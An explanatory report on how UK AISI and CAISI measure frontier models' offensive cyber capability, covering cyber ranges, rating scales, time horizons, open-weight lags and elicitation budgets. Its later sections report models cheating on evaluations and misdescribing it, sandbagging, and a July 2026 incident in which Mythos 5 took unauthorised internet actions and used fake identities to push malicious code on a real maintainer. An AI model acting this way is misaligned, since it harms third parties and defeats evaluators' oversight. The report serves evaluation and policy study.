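AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much weaker evidence that it falls below such a threshold, because they show only that the model did not succeed on one network with one set-up. All the doubts about stalled attempts also apply to these failures.

### Three cautions about the result

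UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards, as was standard in its cyber testing. The help an attacker would get from the commercial GPT-6.2 Astra depends on how well those safeguards work, which Zero Energy did not test.

The network also had no security team to investigate suspicious activity, lock accounts or disconnect a computer during the attack, although its controls were stronger than those of The Last Ones.

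The third problem was that AISI had misconfigured part of the range, which gave the models an unintended foothold inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes it as a head start. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside than that they can break into one from outside.

The mistake doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and if it faced the same misconfigured network, the foothold alone can't have been enough to complete the attack. Real companies also make configuration errors, often without finding out, so a carefully secured network with one accidental hole may be more realistic than the perfect one AISI meant to build. During the summer of 2026, models from four developers reached real systems in the course of security tests. *AI is set to help cyber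 attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

### The NCSC's response

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh argued that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The post called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The post also told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates quickly.

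The NCSC issued its advice before knowing whether a range result would carry over to real attacks. This is reasonable because the advice is good security practice, worth following even if the test overstated the danger. Officials would need better evidence for a more disruptive step, such as asking a company to delay a release.

### Does an undefended range overstate the danger?

A range result can be read as an upper limit on what a model could do to a real company, because a competent security team watches for activity that a range lets the model carry out freely. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted almost two days, which would give defenders a good deal of time to notice. As with the short tasks, a model that faces no penalty for mistakes in testing has no reason to be careful. AISI acknowledged this limitation in April, when it said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview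 could attack well-defended systems.

The record of real attacks somewhat supports this reading. Epoch AI describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do, or that people were at least too worried about it. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by early November software companies were fixing record numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. This is fairly weak evidence about the Astra models, because it reflects what attackers had managed with the models they could use, mostly with safeguards on, and because some break-ins are discovered only months later.

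Ranges may also understate the danger, because many real networks are less secure than the simulated ones. The NCSC's own statements suggest this. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the expected rise in incidents would come from flaws that people had tolerated for too long, not from new kinds of attack invented by AI. An older NCSC statement on ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, said that most such incidents resulted from poor basic security rather than sophisticated technique.

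NCSC analysts also expect a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. Dave Chismon, another senior official at the agency, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If they are right, a large company with a well-staffed security team could use AI to protect itself better while a small supplier with no security staff falls further behind.

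The low cost of each run makes the second reading more worrying. At a median of $168 a run, an attacker with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra and no safeguards could try a hundred companies for about $17,000. Even if defenders stopped ninety of the attacks, the other ten might succeed. A human team that needs days of expert work for each target has to choose its victims more carefully.

Which reading is right depends on whose network an official is worried about. For a bank or government department with people watching the network day and night, the lack of defenders in the tests is a serious gap in the evidence, and a success on Zero Energy shows only that the model can handle the technical part of the attack. For a small firm where nobody reads the security alerts, an undefended range is close to the real situation, and The Last Ones may already be harder than the firm's own network. AISI limited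 its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker could already reach, but many organisations fit that description.

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would help answer the first group's question. These ranges would be less useful to the second group, and officials could wrongly conclude that a model was safe in general because it had failed against good defenders.

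The lack of defenders helps an evaluator show that a model is not capable enough. If a model can't complete an attack when no one is defending the network, it is unlikely to complete the same attack on its own when someone is. But an attacker can choose a different attack. A badly run network may offer a route with far fewer than 32 steps, which a model that always stalls halfway through The Last Ones could still complete.

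## Comparing a model with earlier models

A benchmark score means little to an official who has never seen the test, so government evaluators usually compare a new model with one that people already know. CAISI concluded in July 2026 that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were "similar to" those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In its summary of the joint Kimi K3 study, AISI said that the model trails the leading closed American models. In other cases, evaluators report a lag, the number of months between a model's release and the earlier release of a leading model with similar scores.

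If evaluators run two models on the same tasks with the same software, a weakness in the set-up tends to lower both scores, so the ranking may still be right. Evaluators who compare models also don't have to say how much capability is dangerous. But "similar to Opus 4.6" is reassuring only if someone has shown that Opus 4.6 was not dangerous, and the institutes avoid such judgments.

### How CAISI puts models on one scale

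CAISI has results for dozens of models, but not for every model on every test. It combines the results with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. If many students answer overlapping sets of questions, a statistician can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

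p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, θ − δ is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and approaches zero as it falls below. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of which models solved which tasks.

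The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ), so a fixed difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales its chart so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10 on the same task, so it succeeds in 1 in 11 attempts, or about 9% of the time.

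The same 400 points look very different on easier and harder tasks:

| Stronger model's success rate | Success rate of a model 400 points lower |
|---|---|
| 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |

The two models look almost equally good on a very easy task, and both will probably fail a very hard one if the evaluator runs only a few attempts. A benchmark separates models well only if many of its tasks are moderately difficult for them.

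The scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every model's ability and every task's difficulty would leave all the predicted success rates unchanged. A score of 800 therefore means nothing by itself, and evaluators would need other evidence to determine the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

CAISI uses the simplest version of the method, which gives each model a single ability score. It says it chose this version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. This version implies that the model with the higher score has a better chance of succeeding at every task. That is hard to reconcile with the July results, in which Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but not on CTF-Archive. A single score can't show that difference, and which model scores higher depends partly on how many tasks of each kind the evaluators include. If all tasks count equally,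 a model that is exceptional at writing exploits and mediocre at everything else gets a middling score, even though an attacker would use it to write exploits.

### CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used this method in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. These are the scores across all the subjects it tested:

| Model | Score, with 95% confidence interval |
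|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, the formula predicts that V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

CAISI converts such a gap into months by finding when the leading American models had the new model's score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released some eight months earlier, so CAISI reported a lag of about eight months. If GPT-5 also scored around 800, the best public American models had gained about 460 points in that time, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin on V4 Pro's score would equal only about half a month of progress.

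The choice of tests made a much bigger difference. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI had committed to its own benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. V4 Pro did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had left out, including CTF-Archive, so it was eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks.

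The eight-month figure is also weak evidence about cyberattacks, because it mostly reflects results in other subjects. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so cyber counted for a fifth of the result. The only cyber benchmark was CTF-Archive, and CAISI had V4 Pro's results for only some of its challenges. It used item response theory to predict the rest.

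By July, CAISI had a separate scale for cyber, based on ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and two older benchmarks. On that scale, it judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. Models judged similar may still differ somewhat. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CTF-Archive, while CAISI had reported 46% for Opus 4.6 in May. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so the difference could be due to chance, but it could also be real.

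### Measuring ability in human working time

AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a set rate of reliability, usually 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. In AISI's published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI expects it to succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's narrow suite.

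To calculate horizons, AISI needs to know how long each task takes a human. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Both the measured and estimated times are uncertain because some experts work faster than others. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI, since models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that take people much longer.

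AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the leading models. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow 2.8-fold to about 45 minutes at the slower rate, and 5.9-fold to more than an hour and a half at the faster one.

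The February estimate rests on few models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one of them. Other groups' results show similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 offensive cyber tasks, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

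Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because its tasks had become too easy. To find the length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, evaluators need tasks long enough for the model to fail sometimes. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

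The token limit affects the result. Lyptus Research's estimate of GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the model had ten million tokens instead of two million. AISI has also found that raising such limits changes how fast the leading models appear to be improving. Horizons are useful for comparing models tested under the same limit, but they are a poor guide to the longest task an attacker using more tokens could complete.

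Hours of expert work are still easier for an outsider to understand than points on CAISI's scale, because an official can picture what a skilled person gets done in an afternoon. But the tasks in the suite are self-contained, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a full day's work on a real intrusion.

### Why the published lags differ

UK AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as the best models released four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, according to internal tests that AISI has not published in full.

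Epoch AI made its own estimate in October, after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index that combines scores from many cyber benchmarks. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the index, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. They caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

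| Source | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, including cyber | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |

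Most of the differences between these figures could come from how the evaluators measured the gap, so it may not have shrunk between May and July and grown again by October.

CAISI and AISI reached different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind leading models. CAISI's estimate covers all subjects, while AISI's covers only cyber. AISI also matched V4 Pro to the closest earlier model, Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) interpreted AISI's results as placing V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, from August 2025. On that reading, the lag is between five and eight months, so the two institutes may disagree less than it seems from their headlines. Leading models come out only every few months, so a small change in a score can switch the closest match and move the lag by about three months.

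V4 Pro also did worse on UK AISI's simulated networks than on its short tasks. On The Last Ones, it scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best cyber models even at release. That puts V4 Pro at least seven months behind the leaders on this test, at or beyond the top of AISI's 4-to-7-month range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks, but these results may still be more relevant to an official worried about complete attacks.

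Epoch AI's figure seems to use a different starting date. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out in March and April, six to seven months before Epoch AI published its estimate in October. But GLM-5.3 was already available by then. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Epoch AI counted from one release to the other, as AISI does, the lag would be about five months, close to AISI's figure for GLM-5.2 on short tasks.

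Both ways of counting the lag are reasonable. The time between releases shows how long defenders have before a similar model appears without the same safeguards, while the time up to today shows how far the best open-weight model now trails, and it grows until a new one comes out. An official comparing two published lags should check how each was counted.

The measured lag also depends on the benchmarks used. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model constructs exploits, while AISI's short tasks cover a wider range of skills. The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are further behind in cyber than in other subjects. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026, shorter than its later figure for cyber. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months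 behind in cyber.

A change of a month or two between reports is therefore weak evidence that the gap is closing or widening. AISI's finding that the gap narrowed after 2025 is more credible because AISI made both measurements itself, but the finding still depends on very few models.

### Does "behind" mean "not dangerous"?

All these lags describe relative capability, or how a model compares with other models. The danger to a hospital or a bank depends on absolute capability, or what the model can do to a network. A developer's successive models can stay the same distance behind the leaders while their absolute capability rises quickly.

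Suppose the leading model's time horizon is 60 minutes and doubles every 4.7 months, and the best open-weight model is always six months behind. The open-weight model's horizon is then about 25 minutes. A year later, the leading model's horizon is almost six hours and the open-weight model's is almost two and a half. An evaluator would report "six months behind" both times, even though the open-weight model can now do tasks more than twice as long as the leading model could a year earlier.

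A weaker model's lag behind the leader can shrink while the difference in capability stays the same or grows. AISI's estimate of the lag fell from a midpoint of 8 months to one of 5.5. With a doubling time of 8 months for the first lag and 4.7 months for the second, the difference in capability grew from one doubling to about 1.2. This is only a rough illustration, because AISI's two estimates of the doubling time cover overlapping periods.

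GLM-5.3 is a good test of whether a model that trails the leaders can be assumed not to be dangerous. It was clearly behind the leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Mantell and Stewart put at 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index, 11 points above it. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trailed the leaders.

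But the same result was the best Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute compared GLM-5.3 with its predecessor instead of the leading models, and found that its ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 can therefore seem reassuring or alarming, depending largely on which model the evaluator compares it with.

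Direct tests of what GLM-5.3 can do are more informative. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it was strong at building complete exploits on its own, an ability they say first appeared in Mythos Preview five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They report that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing, so a model six or seven months behind was capable of serious harm.

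An open-weight model that lags behind a closed one should give attackers little marginal uplift if they can already get the closed model's full help, but often they can't. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and providers of public models filter requests and ban accounts. CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it tested those two models without the system-level safeguards that their public versions have. Even though GLM-5.2 is less capable, it could provide a lot of uplift to an attacker whom those safeguards would have stopped.

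Cost also complicates the argument, because uplift includes doing the same thing more cheaply. UK AISI found that, at advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models always solved. An attacker with a fixed budget could attempt about 45 times as many such tasks with V4 Pro, but the savings would not help with an attack that V4 Pro can't carry out.

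Comparing each new model only with the latest available one can also hide a large change. If each model in a series scores 100 points above the last on CAISI's scale, each step multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, and an evaluator might fairly call each model a modest advance on what attackers already had. After five steps, the odds have multiplied by almost 18, yet evaluators may never have found a release that looked dangerous. Comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one as well would avoid this problem.

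Lags are more useful for planning. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities spread without the same safeguards. In July it would not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had come close to both on Epoch AI's index, so defenders had four to five months to prepare.

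The leading models have kept improving, and AISI described the Zero Energy results in December as evidence of a rapid advance since April. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. If the lag stays between four and seven months, a comparable open-weight model would arrive between January and April 2027.

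## How much effort evaluators make to find a model's best performance

A model that completes an attack in a test can do at least that much, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a demonstrated success a lower bound on capability. A low score is evidence of low capability only if the evaluators tried hard enough that a more capable model would have done better.

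Evaluators call the work of finding a model's best performance "elicitation". It includes deciding how long a model may work, how many tries it gets, what software connects it to its tools and whether its safeguards are on. These choices can change the score. CAISI says it tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software problems, probably because its instructions, software and token budget differ from theirs.

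The two institutes used these limits for the open-weight results they published in July 2026:

| Test | Limit per attempt | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 5 per task |
| AISI, full suite of 96 short tasks | 50 million tokens | not stated |
| AISI, The Last Ones | 100 million tokens | 10 |
| CAISI, CTF-Archive | 1 million weighted tokens | not stated |
| CAISI, ExploitBench | 300 messages | not stated |

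### More attempts and longer attempts

Repeating a test helps when success depends partly on luck. AISI makes only five attempts at each short task, half as many as on its ranges. A model that solves a task one time in ten will fail all five attempts 59% of the time.

A longer attempt gives the model more time to explore and correct its mistakes. Ten attempts of 5 million tokens can't always replace one of 50 million, because each new attempt starts without the progress made in earlier ones.

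In a study published in March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular tested the effect of letting models work for much longer than evaluators usually do, up to 50 million tokens in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but newer ones gained more.

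Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at 5.4 points each. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 50% at roughly 650 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million would think the model almost harmless, and even a test with 50 million would not show its best performance.

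*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern on AISI's simulated networks, where performance showed no sign of levelling off at the budgets tested. No model completed The Last Ones until AISI allowed it at least 30 million tokens.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most relevant to a serious attack. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Token use rose with human time to the power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

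When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's time horizon went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate for the strongest models went from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in the suite takes an expert only 12 hours. AISI also found that the past year's trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, so tests with the lower limit had understated both the models' ability and their rate of progress.

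A single long attempt is not very expensive. In the March study, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, or 535 runs. At $10 each, that would cost a little over $5,000 per model, though prices vary a lot between models. The same paper finds that 20 runs with only 1 million tokens can distinguish one generation of models from the next. But it is hard to predict from limited data which new tasks a new model will be able to solve, and an evaluator needs to know this before ruling a capability out.

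An attacker would not necessarily choose the largest budget. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. A $2 attempt that works one time in fifty costs $100 per success on average, while a $10 attempt that works one time in four costs $40. AISI and Irregular found that this cost falls as the budget grows, then rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A criminal group would probably choose a budget near the one with the lowest cost per success, but a government after one particular target might pay far more.

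METR (2026) argues that a single score is enough when extra spending barely changes it, but that evaluators otherwise need a measure that accounts for spending. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes plotting performance against computing power. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and is working on ways to check whether the set of tasks the models can solve has stopped growing. If more tokens no longer help, a low score is much better evidence that a model can't do the tasks, although it might still do better with other software.

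### How CAISI counts tokens

CAISI's limit of 1 million tokens looks much stricter than AISI's limits, but CAISI counts tokens differently:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is the text the model writes. Unique input counts each piece of text the model reads once, while total input counts it again every time the model rereads it. Total input grows quickly because the software sends the model the record of its work at every step. The weights resemble commercial prices, which are usually lower for reading than for writing and lowest for rereading.

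Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 800,000 tokens of different text, but rereading brings its total input to 20 million. The weighted count is 784,000 (200,000 for writing, 184,000 for first readings and 400,000 for rereading), which is within CAISI's limit. The unweighted count is more than 20 million. AISI states its budgets in total tokens, and if these include rereading, the same attempt would reach the 2.5 million limit long before it finished. CAISI's budget may therefore be more generous for short tasks, even though it is a smaller number.

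### Software, message limits and numerical precision

Evaluators call the software around a model a scaffold. CAISI used a standard scaffold, the ReAct agent included in AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect. For ExploitBench, it adjusted the scaffold to closely match the benchmark's public version.

Using the same scaffold for every model simplifies comparison, but that scaffold may suit some models better than others. GPT-5.5 completed one ExploitBench exploit only after Lee and Brumley moved the model to OpenAI's own coding tool. The wording of instructions can also matter. On mathematics tests, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for GLM-5.2 and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

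The 300-message limit on ExploitBench applies regardless of message length, so it favors models that do more work in each message. A token limit is harder on models that write at length. The newer models in Irregular's 1,000-turn tests were still benefiting from extra turns well into the tests, so 300 messages may be too few for some exploits. CAISI doesn't report how the scores would change with a higher limit.

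CAISI also stored each of GLM-5.2's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, in 8 bits instead of 16. This roughly halves the memory needed but rounds the numbers more coarsely. Z.ai itself seems to serve the 8-bit version to customers, so this was a reasonable choice.

CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one of science questions and one of competition mathematics, to check that neither the rounding nor a set-up mistake had weakened the model. It reproduced Z.ai's results. The check is valuable because a badly configured model can look much less capable than it is. But answering exam questions is quite different from carrying out an attack over hundreds of steps, where small errors might accumulate. CAISI couldn't run the same check on a cyber test because Z.ai had not published any cyber scores.

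### Safeguards and refusals

As in the Kimi K3 study, CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed models it compared with GLM-5.2. When a program grades tasks by checking for a flag, a refusal gets the same score as a failure from lack of skill. If a model refuses a quarter of the tasks and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 45%, and someone who sees only that score will underestimate the model's ability.

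CAISI left the model-level safeguards on in every model. It doesn't explain why, but an obvious practical reason is that a provider can switch off a filter without changing the model, while removing trained-in refusals means altering the model itself, which might also affect its skills. Outside evaluators can't make that change to a closed model without the developer's help.

The choice matters most for open-weight models, because attackers can remove those refusals from their own copies. The original version may therefore be less useful than the one a determined attacker would run. Refusals are unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's low ExploitBench score. In separate tests, CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but UK AISI made sure that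 these refusals did not hold up its testing.

### Are open-weight models tested hard enough?

UK AISI acknowledges that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it did not tune its methods to them. It gives no measurement to support "slightly". UK AISI does know how to study the problem, since it published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025.

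Some security practitioners think the underestimate is larger. They argue that certain open-weight models, particularly Kimi K3, use so many tokens that a fixed limit stops them while they are still making progress. They also say that AISI's budgets count text again whenever a model rereads it, which would make 100 million tokens a much smaller budget than it sounds. One practitioner found GLM-5.2 better at security research than Opus 4.6, which ranks ahead of it in AISI's network tests. The same practitioner found that GLM-5.2 gets worse quickly as the record of its work grows. The evidence for these objections is mostly personal experience and small private tests.

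UK AISI's results address part of the objection. When it raised the limit on short tasks twentyfold, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models as before. They should have caught up if the smaller limit had been holding them back more than the others. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11.

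GLM-5.2 was therefore not slow, at least early in the attack, though the long record may still have caused the stall. These results also don't resolve the objection about Kimi K3, which may use tokens quite differently.

There is also a good argument that equal token limits favour expensive models. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus 4.6 run, an attacker could run V4 Pro for far longer than AISI did. AISI's comparison doesn't show what V4 Pro could achieve with that budget.

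### Prohibited shortcuts

A model can also capture a flag by breaking the rules of the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts a model as cheating when it reaches its goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules. For example, some models searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked computers that were not part of the task.

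The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and puts GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%. The true rates may be higher, because AISI looked for cheating with another AI model, which may have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones.

Evaluators can't rely on the models to disclose their cheating. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, their answers described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI staff read the records of attempts before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has affected the published scores.

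Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which is the safer mistake for an evaluator who wants to rule a capability out. If evaluators count a cheating attempt as a failure, they may underestimate the model, because they still don't know whether it could have solved the task properly. They would learn more by removing the shortcut and running the test again. Taking the shortcut may also be evidence of skill, since a model that breaks into the computer running the test has shown hacking ability even though it failed the task.

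### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this strategically, it would have to recognise that it was being tested, have some reason to hide its ability and fail believably. Giving the model more tokens or a better scaffold wouldn't necessarily help the evaluators, because it could still fail on purpose.

In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of an exercise that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Evaluators can look for suspicious patterns, such as a model failing easy tasks but solving harder ones of the same kind. A model that held back evenly across tasks would be harder to catch, because it would look like a weaker model. Neither institute's report on GLM-5.2 mentions signs of sandbagging.

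A model's hidden ability contributes to uplift only if attackers can use it. The danger is that a model would hide a skill during testing and then use it in a real attack.

### The July 2026 incident

The most serious rule-breaking in AISI's tests happened in late July 2026, when AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 attempts between them. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the models access to the open internet, mainly so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

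According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 attempts.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a real maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

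The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The team found the problem through general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching these tests as they ran.

AISI had given the models their internet connection, so they had not escaped from their sealed-off computers. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a model also went outside its task in some attempts where it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had not told the models to leave real people alone, because it had not previously been clear that they needed this instruction.

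The incident also made the test results harder to interpret, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. When evaluators calculate a success rate from ten attempts, they usually treat the attempts as independent, which is wrong if one attempt can build on another. The incident also showed that Mythos 5 could plan and sustain a deception of real people, even though this one failed. AISI's short tasks don't measure that ability.

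AISI published a further analysis on 23 October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. If they can recognise tests, evaluators have more reason to worry about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

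### Testing without open internet access

On 1 October, UK AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing after the pause that followed the incident. AISI used to give models open internet access by default in its cyber tests. Under the policy in its incident report, staff must now justify giving a model access, and network controls limit what the model can reach.

Real attackers can look up how an unfamiliar product works, download a specialised tool or write to an employee of the company they are attacking. A model tested without open internet access has only what the evaluators provide, and it may fail only because something was missing. AISI can supply a good deal in advance, including standard security tools and saved copies of technical documents, but not a tool that nobody expected the model to need.

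The human side of an attack is harder to reproduce because UK AISI can't let models practise deception on the public, but it can simulate the people and systems involved. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach victims through software they depend on. Such simulations can show whether a model will try an attack, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would work, since a simulated person may be easier or harder to fool than a real one.

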